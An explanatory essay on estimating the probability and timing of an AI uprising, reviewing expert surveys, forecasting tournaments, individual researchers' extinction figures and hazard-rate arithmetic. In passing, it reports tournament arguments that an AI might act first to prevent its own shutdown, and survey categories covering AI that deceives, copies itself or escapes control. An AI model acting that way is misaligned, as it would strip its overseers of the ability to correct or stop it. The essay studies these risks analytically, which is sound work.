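Forecasters can calculate with ranges as they do with single numbers. Suppose an uprising requires three steps, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 40–80%, 20–60% and 10–50%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The lowest product is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.8%, and the highest is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. Reporting "between 0.8% and 24%" is more informative than reporting "possible", and more honest than reporting the product of the midpoints, 7.2%, which looks as if it came from a measurement.

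But she has to choose the ends of the range, and a lower limit of 0.1% is no easier to justify than an estimate of 2%. If she includes every figure that someone might defend, the range can become too wide to be useful. Laplace's rule alone gives figures from 0.003% to 67%, depending on which of the three starting dates she uses.

New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's range is 0.1% to 10%, and she then learns something that is ten times as likely if an uprising is coming as if it is not. Her odds at each end go up tenfold, and the range becomes roughly 1% to 53%. A forecaster who starts with 0 to 100%, to avoid assuming anything, would still have 0 to 100% after any amount of this kind of evidence.

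This difficulty matters most when she has to make a decision. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of an uprising is above 1%, she can't decide whether to take it from a range of 0.1% to 10%. She could use the middle of the range, but then she would be relying on a single number again, which she was trying to avoid. She would also have to choose which middle to use. The point halfway between the two ends is about 5%, but 1% is also a middle, because it is ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper end.

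## What experts and forecasters have estimated

The main expert surveys include questions about the probability of events that overlap with a robot insurrection, such as human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human power, but none about an insurrection itself. An expert's probability for an insurrection could be higher or lower than their answer to any of these questions.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the ninth wave of a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fifty-nine attendees of a summit on existential risk gave estimates in February 2026. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey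 in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the results. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart wrote a journal article about AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and Hadshar wrote a post about the 2022 tournament with its organisers.

| Source, and when people answered | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Median | Distance from an uprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
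| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on its panel | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow AI progress: 0.08%, 1%, 2%. Rapid: 1%, 5%, 10% | Far: leaves out a takeover with few deaths, and doesn't require machines to resist control |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Medium: includes nearly any uprising, but also nuclear war and plagues |
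| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (a mean) | Very far: humanity could recover, and people could be to blame |
| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers in all | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% | Fairly near: also includes misuse and people handing over power |
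| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | The same | None | 5% | Fairly near, for the same reason |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | A separate group of AI researchers | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% | Nearest: leaves out most misuse |
| Hadshar, 2022 | 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | Far: leaves out any uprising that more people survive |

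### The 2026 panels

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be in each of two scenarios. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

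Both sets of answers are conditional probabilities, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. The medians for 2100 are 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. A reader who accepts these medians and gives the rapid world a 25% chance and the slow world a 75% chance should have an overall estimate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for people and laws to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments into protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%.

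*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar threshold, about 10% of the world's population, for disasters that humanity could eventually recover from. An uprising might kill far fewer people, and a war fought with AI weapons could kill a billion with human generals still in command on both sides.

Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold, counting an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost. Over three rounds, their experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. This procedure, the Delphi method, is meant to remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried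 on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and copying themselves. That category includes harm from criminals who misuse such a system as well as from a system that escapes control.

The estimates from the institute's panel give some reason to doubt the 21.5% figure. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, which is lower than 21.5% even though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. The comparison is rough because Saeri and colleagues report means rather than medians, and their scale also counts intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. But experts may also give higher probabilities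 when they see a long list of specific dangers.

One of the 24 risks, AI systems that pursue goals of their own, is much closer to an uprising. The experts did not place it among the five most severe. When they assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions, all 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but only five others had more than a 10% chance. So even with precautions, the experts on average thought there was a 5–10% chance that such systems would do at least Katrina-sized damage by 2030. Nearly all of that damage could happen without the systems coming close to taking power from humans.

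The summit's 59 respondents gave the highest median in the table, 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%. The question did not mention AI, and respondents interpreted it differently, so two people who both answered 25% could disagree about whether an uprising is likely. One respondent wrote that most of his probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which he thought might not be a bad thing. A third would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no humans left in their present form.

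### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts uses a larger and less specialised sample. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues for AI research in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%.

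This doubling probably exaggerates how far opinion moved, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People who answer such questions favour round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. Suppose 49 people in a group of 100 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If two people switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, though the other 98 have not changed their answers. In December 2024, across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, just enough to make the median 10%.

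In 2023, AI Impacts put three versions of a question to separate groups, and the third version comes close to describing an uprising. The first covered extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, the second covered the same outcome within a hundred years, and the third covered that outcome if caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. This looks impossible because a catastrophe from uncontrollable AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI, so by the conjunction rule it can't be more probable than AI catastrophe in general.

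No individual researcher necessarily broke the rule, because each answered only one version. The pattern resembles Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the forecasters, in which the group that read about an invasion of Poland gave a higher probability of a diplomatic break. The words "inability to control" describe a mechanism that a respondent might not have thought of, and so help her picture how the catastrophe would happen. A respondent who reads the general version has to think of the routes herself and may stop after one or two. Round numbers then enlarge the difference between the medians. According to IFLScience, which quotes the 2023 paper, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of roughly 10% or more, depending on the wording. That gap of about ten percentage points is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

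These medians are inconsistent, because the probability of catastrophe from loss of control can't exceed the probability of catastrophe from AI of any kind. A reader who accepts the 10% for loss of control would need to raise the general figure from 5% to at least 10%, and higher if she thinks misuse could also end in extinction, while a reader who accepts the general 5% would need to lower the figure for loss of control to 5% or less. The question about loss of control also covers more than an uprising, since people could lose control of a system that never resists them.

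Respondents also worry more about other things. In the latest survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with only 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because a researcher can give a risk that probability and still worry more about something else.

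Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. The difference between answers to the general and narrower questions gives this objection some support, because it shows that a few extra words can change the results. It doesn't show that researchers would have answered "zero" to a more neutral question. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad human-level AI would be overall, with "extremely bad" as one of several outcomes, and 38% of respondents still gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. Of those who expected more harm than good, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

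Some surveys measure plausibility rather than probability. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% of them found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These ratings can't be compared with the medians in the table.

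### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months on their forecasts, whereas most survey respondents spend a few minutes on a question. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute gave prizes for the most useful explanations.

It also aimed to reward accuracy, which is difficult when a forecast is for 2100. For the long-range questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which scores participants on how closely they predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters. The hope is that people who are good at predicting informed opinion are also good at judging the facts. Hadshar mentions some evidence for this on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for distant ones.

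The median superforecaster's final estimate was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert's was 3%. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Estimates varied much more between individuals than between the two groups. Among superforecasters who didn't answer zero, the highest estimate of extinction was about 100 billion times the lowest. Participants debated for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

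Participants who scored well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but this group had only five people. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so high scores may partly reflect familiarity with other participants.

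After the tournament, the institute tested whether the gap arose because superforecasters expected advanced AI to come later, or not at all. It asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The comparison is inexact because the follow-up asked about extinction without specifying that AI caused it. The experts' figure had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high under the assumption, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such machines exist.

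In the teams' written reasons, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that an AI would have little reason to attack the millions of people who live in remote places, that humans would defend themselves, and that nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others replied that people would hand over critical systems because doing so would be much more efficient, that an AI might act first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once.

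The arguments about logistics and remote villages are good reasons to doubt extinction, but not an uprising. Machines that controlled the world's power stations, factories and armies would have taken lasting power even if they left every mountain village alone. A superforecaster who found these arguments decisive could consistently give extinction a 0.1% chance and an uprising 5%, but the tournament had no question about the probability of an uprising.

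The tournament's question about the death of over 10% of humanity is close enough to the institute's 2026 question to compare the answers. In 2022 the AI experts' medians were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, with no assumption about progress. In 2026 the panel's experts gave 1%, 5% and 10% if progress was rapid, and much less if it was slow. So the long-range estimates have not risen, despite major advances in AI, while AI Impacts' median doubled over a shorter period. Neither result is strong evidence about how expert opinion is changing. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, most of them were not on the 2026 panel, and the two groups may have included different shares of people who work on AI risk.

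### Who answers, and how to average them

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is. The researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate the effect of this bias in an online discussion of the 2023 results, published as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. Christiano supposed that researchers with this level of concern were three times as likely to respond as the others. If their true share of the field is *s*, their share among respondents is 3*s* ÷ (3*s* + 1 − *s*). Setting this equal to 40% gives *s* = 18%, so even with a bias this strong, nearly one in five AI researchers would put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

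The bias could also run the other way. People who think AI is extremely dangerous may avoid building it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about the field. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Those researchers see unreleased systems first. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Her sample does have a clear advantage over the summit's, because researchers can publish machine learning papers without having any opinion about extinction, while hardly anyone attends a summit on existential risk without taking the subject seriously.

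A large number of answers can also contain very little independent judgement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that the models' answers probably echo their training data, which includes the published surveys of experts. Human experts' answers are not fully independent either, though the problem is less severe.

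In all these surveys the mean is well above the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 18.7%, much like the real figures for 2023. Because most answers are small and none can be below zero, a very high answer can raise the mean much more than a very low one can lower it. If the two lowest respondents said one in a million instead of 1%, the mean would fall only to 18.5%.

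A newspaper can therefore report the same survey as "researchers see a 5% chance", using the median, or as "researchers see a 16% chance", using the mean. Someone who doesn't know which of the ten is right, and gives each equal weight, should use the mean, for the same reason that the ordinary average was correct for the gambler with two urns. But two people's answers make up three-quarters of that mean. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those two answers are, and would still be 5% if both had been 11%. The full list of answers is more useful than either figure, since it shows that the ten disagree too much for any average to represent a shared view.

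### Figures from individuals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His estimate is about systems that companies have not yet built. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low", a qualification that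 most headlines left out.

That estimate is far above what the 2026 panel expected. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave only a 5% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, rather than everyone. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article compares the two estimates. It concludes that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, but that it probably won't, although the odds remain worryingly high.

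Several well-known researchers backed Hubinger. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is much closer to an uprising than what Hubinger described, but Christiano gave no number.

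Others gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put human extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be ranked against Hubinger's because Irving's might cover centuries and Williams's overall estimate depends on how likely he thinks a slowdown is.

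Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to making such estimates at all. Scripps News quotes her as saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Hubinger's estimate is hard to falsify because he gave extinction a 10% chance, so humanity's survival until 2036 would count only slightly against it. But a sceptic's estimate of one in a million is just as hard to refute by waiting.

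The lowest estimates come from people who tend to avoid giving numbers. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has declined to give a precise figure but considers extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. The philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed in 2021, put the danger from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in 5 million. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, calls extinction "pretty unlikely" but thinks the chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Covid is fairly high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the opposite extreme, also avoids percentages. He is close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, but that doesn't tell us how likely he thinks it is that someone will.

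In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction through a takeover, which is close to the figure in Hubinger's remark that made headlines. The chance of extinction within the next decade would be lower, because Greenblatt's estimate includes deaths long after the takeover.

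### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Soares and Kestin, the physicist who chaired the discussion, report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

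About 180 people attended a short talk, a conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and a round of questions, which together took about an hour. Of these people, 89 answered both before and after. Their median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but their mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up, and 6 moved down. The people who knew least changed most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down, and the group became considerably more confident in its answers. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

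The rise is too large to be chance, so something about the event changed people's answers, but the survey can't show what. Some participants may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have felt that a higher number was the polite answer after listening to the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The survey didn't include a second audience that heard a sceptic give the talk, and nobody asked the participants again a month later. The results also don't show whether the new estimates were more accurate than the old ones.

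The median AI researcher in 2023 had answered 5% to a similar question, which did not assume that development continues unimpeded. The starting level is also weak evidence of what the public thinks, because people who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

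Kestin and Soares offered respondents seven probability ranges, each with a description. The 20–40% range was labelled "possible but unlikely", and the lowest range, under 5%, was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". A respondent who thought the chance was 2% and would call that "possible but unlikely" had no range that matched both her number and her description. The analysis recorded every answer in the lowest range as 2.5%, whether the respondent thought the chance was 2% or one in a billion.

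## Giving a date to an event without precedent

In June 2015 Ian Sample, the Guardian's science editor, wrote about the surge of alarm over intelligent machines. Hot Air's *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015) quoted the article on 27 June, and Truthdig's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* summarizes it more fully. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, told Sample that "we really have no idea how to make a human level AI". He still gave dates, calling human-level AI "possible but unlikely" between 2025 and 2050 and "increasingly likely, but still not certain" in the second half of the century.

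Each phrase comes with a period, so he commits himself to more than if he had only said "possible". "Unlikely" means that the chance for 2025 to 2050 is below a half, or about 30% if he meant the same as "probably not" on Sherman Kent's scale. "Still not certain" leaves some chance that human-level AI will not exist by 2100, though he doesn't say whether it would then come later or never. "Increasingly likely" is harder to interpret. The chance that something has happened *by* a given year can only rise as the year gets later, so on one reading the phrase adds no information. He probably meant that this chance passes 50% sometime after 2050, or that human-level AI is more likely to arrive in each decade than in the one before.

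He was estimating when human-level AI would arrive, not when it would rebel. Nigel Shadbolt, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton University, told Sample that people could build systems that were an existential threat, but that these would not act "on their own volition". Someone who agreed with both men could expect human-level AI by 2080 and no uprising.

In TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*, Shanahan put the chance of human-level AI within 30 years at "better than fifty-fifty". He spoke of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind as recent, so the 30 years would end in the mid-2040s. This conflicts with the forecast he gave the Guardian, that human-level AI was unlikely before 2050. Perhaps he changed his mind between the two interviews, or perhaps he was answering different questions. He gave TechRadar the odds "in my lifetime" and then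 converted that into 30 years, whereas he gave the Guardian a forecast for two parts of a century.

### Whether, when, and when if at all

Someone who asks for the date of an uprising may want to know whether one will ever happen, how probable it is by a certain year, or when it would come if it came at all. The answers are related:

P(uprising by year *t*) = P(uprising ever) × P(it comes by year *t*, if it ever comes)

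Suppose a man gives an uprising a 4% chance of ever happening, and thinks that if one does come, it is as likely to come before 2060 as after. His probability for an uprising by 2060 is 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%. Because his probability never rises above 4%, he has no median date, which would be the year by which he thinks an uprising is as likely as not. 2060 is only his *conditional* median, and a journalist who wrote that he "expects an uprising around 2060" would be misreporting a 2% chance as an expectation. He has no average date either, because "never" can't be averaged with years.

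A person can give a median date for an event only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of ever happening. Most researchers who call a robot uprising unlikely put the chance lower than that, so declining to give a date may be the correct answer. They could still estimate when an uprising would happen if one ever did, and a reporter who wants a date should ask them for that estimate.

Surveys have often handled "never" awkwardly. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, in four groups that included the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The median answers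 were 2022, 2040 and 2075. But 28 people, or 16.5%, ticked "never" for the 90% mark, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. So 2075 is the median only among people who gave a year. Counting the other 28 as later than everyone else would push the median later or leave it unchanged.

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, a larger share of the audience doubted that machines would ever be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished votes of 123 participants on when this would happen. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and fifty chose "never". If twelve people had switched from the first answer to the second, the median would have been "never".

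In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and included a question about something very close to an uprising, the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Because the question was about an "ultimate" takeover, respondents could judge whether it would ever happen without having any opinion about its date. Michie asked separately how many years it would take machines to reach adult human intelligence.

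### Reading a conditional date

A newer survey asked its "whether" and "when" questions separately, so their answers can be combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

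The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The institute also asked when it would happen, assuming it does, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives an approximate overall forecast.

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

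Experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, so a headline that said "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057, midway between 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

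These products are only approximate, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers does not generally give the median of the products. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 47.5%, 16% and 27%, and the median of these is 27%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

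The panelists were also predicting what panelists will agree on, and a majority might take years to accept that a system had met the definition. An AI company might also have such a system in its own data centre before selling one.

A forecast date for AGI helps date an uprising only if an uprising requires AGI. In that case, an uprising by 2050 can't be more probable than AGI by 2050, so someone who accepts the panel's figures should put it at no more than about 40%. The probability could be much lower, since AGI might not lead to an uprising. The 40% limit is also not strict, because an unreleased system could attempt an uprising before the panel agreed that AGI existed. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an average probability of 18% to an "existential catastrophe" if human-level machines ever exist, but Müller and Bostrom didn't ask them when it would come.

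### From totals to yearly rates

Estimates with different horizons are easier to compare as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the probability of the event is P₁ by one date and P₂ by another date *n* years later, and the hazard rate is the same in each year between them, then

h = 1 − [(1 − P₂) ÷ (1 − P₁)]^(1/n)

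The fraction is the chance of getting through the whole period safely, and its *n*th root is the chance of getting through one year.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, the chance of avoiding one for the next twenty years is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.9596. The twentieth root of that is 0.99794, so the hazard rate, or average annual risk, is about 0.2%. From 2050 to 2100, it is 1 − (0.90 ÷ 0.95)^(1/50), or about 0.1%.

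| Period | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.22% a year | 0.02% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.21% a year | 0.05% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.11% a year | 0.02% a year |

This pattern is hard to see in the cumulative figures. With rapid progress, the yearly danger is highest at the start and halves after 2050. With slow progress, it peaks between 2030 and 2050, perhaps because the panel expected dangerous systems to arrive later in that case. The rates may be imprecise because they come from medians that experts probably rounded. If the median for 2100 had been 12% instead of 10%, the last rate in the rapid column would have been 0.15%.

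Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years works out to at least 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1% a year, which is five times the panel's rate for rapid progress up to 2050. His estimate is for the death of all humans, while the panel's is for the death of a tenth of them. Extinction should be less probable, so the disagreement is larger than a factor of five suggests. The panel's figures also assume rapid progress, while his is an overall estimate, and neither is about an uprising. Some of the reporting gave the time horizon without the number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which could mean 1% a year or one in a billion.

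Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so two people who accept it could still disagree widely about the probability by 2100. If the yearly risk stayed the same until then, the total would be 54%. If the risk ended after the tenth year because people had learned to control the systems, the total would stay at 10%.

A constant hazard rate above zero, however small, makes an event eventually certain. At 0.2% a year, the cumulative probability passes 50% after about 350 years and keeps rising towards 100%. Anyone who says an uprising may never happen must therefore think that the yearly rate could be zero, or that it falls fast enough to keep the cumulative probability from approaching 100%. For example, if the rate is 1% this year and halves every ten years, it never reaches zero, but the chance that an uprising ever happens is only about 14%.

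The rate can also fall without the world becoming safer. A forecaster might give even odds to two views of AI, one in which the chance of an uprising is 2% every year and one in which it is zero. Her rate for next year would be 1%. After fifty years without an uprising, she should give the dangerous view a probability of about 27%, which lowers her yearly rate to about 0.5%. Some of the decline in the panel's rates after 2050 may reflect this kind of learning, rather than a belief that people will solve the problem by then.

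### An event that is certain but has no average date

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) worked out a stranger consequence of this kind of uncertainty for an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress keeps accelerating. An intelligence explosion concerns what AI systems can do. It could happen without an uprising if people kept control of the resulting systems, and machines might attempt an uprising without an explosion.

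Suppose that the first doubling of capability takes *d* months and that each later doubling takes only a fraction *q* of the time that the one before it took. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

d + dq + dq² + … = d ÷ (1 − q)

This is finite as long as *q* is below 1. In the model, q = 2^(−ε), where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly progress speeds up further progress. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and ε = 0.39, which Li and colleagues use as an illustration, *q* is 0.763 and the explosion comes after 19 months. If ε is zero or less, doublings never get any faster and there is no explosion. For a system whose growth accelerates continuously, the waiting time is

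T = 1/(εg)

where *g* is the present growth rate. The important feature is that ε is in the denominator. When ε is small, the wait is enormous.

Nobody knows the value of ε. To see why this matters, suppose that *g* is 1 a year, so that T = 1/ε years, and that ε is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. An explosion is then certain. There is a 50% chance that ε is above 0.5, which would make the wait less than two years, so the median wait is two years. The mean wait is the sum of the contributions from each range of values of ε.

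| ε between | Probability | Wait | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 1 to 2 years | 0.69 years |
| 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 to 4 years | 0.69 years |
| 1/8 and 1/4 | 1/8 | 4 to 8 years | 0.69 years |
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 1/16 | 8 to 16 years | 0.69 years |

Each row is half as probable as the one above it, but its waits are twice as long, so every row adds the same amount to the mean. Because ε can be arbitrarily close to zero, the rows never end and the mean, ∫₀¹ dε/ε, is infinite. If ε had to be at least 0.01, the mean would be only about 4.7 years.

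Li and colleagues proved this for a more realistic version in which improvements arrive at random times. They took a published range of estimates for the returns to AI research, which includes values on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, and fitted a probability curve to it. On that curve, the chance of an explosion is 74%. If there is one, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4% chance that it takes more than ten. The expected wait is infinite because ε is uncertain. The randomness of individual discoveries wouldn't make it infinite, since very long runs of bad luck are too rare.

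Two forecasters could use the same model and truthfully report different results, one that the explosion, if it happens, will probably come within a year and a half, and the other that the average wait for it is infinite. The average is therefore useless for predicting when an explosion will happen. The 17.3 months is a conditional median, like the panel's 2050, so it applies only if the event happens. The overall chance of an explosion is 74%, and the chance of one within 17.3 months is half that, or 37%.

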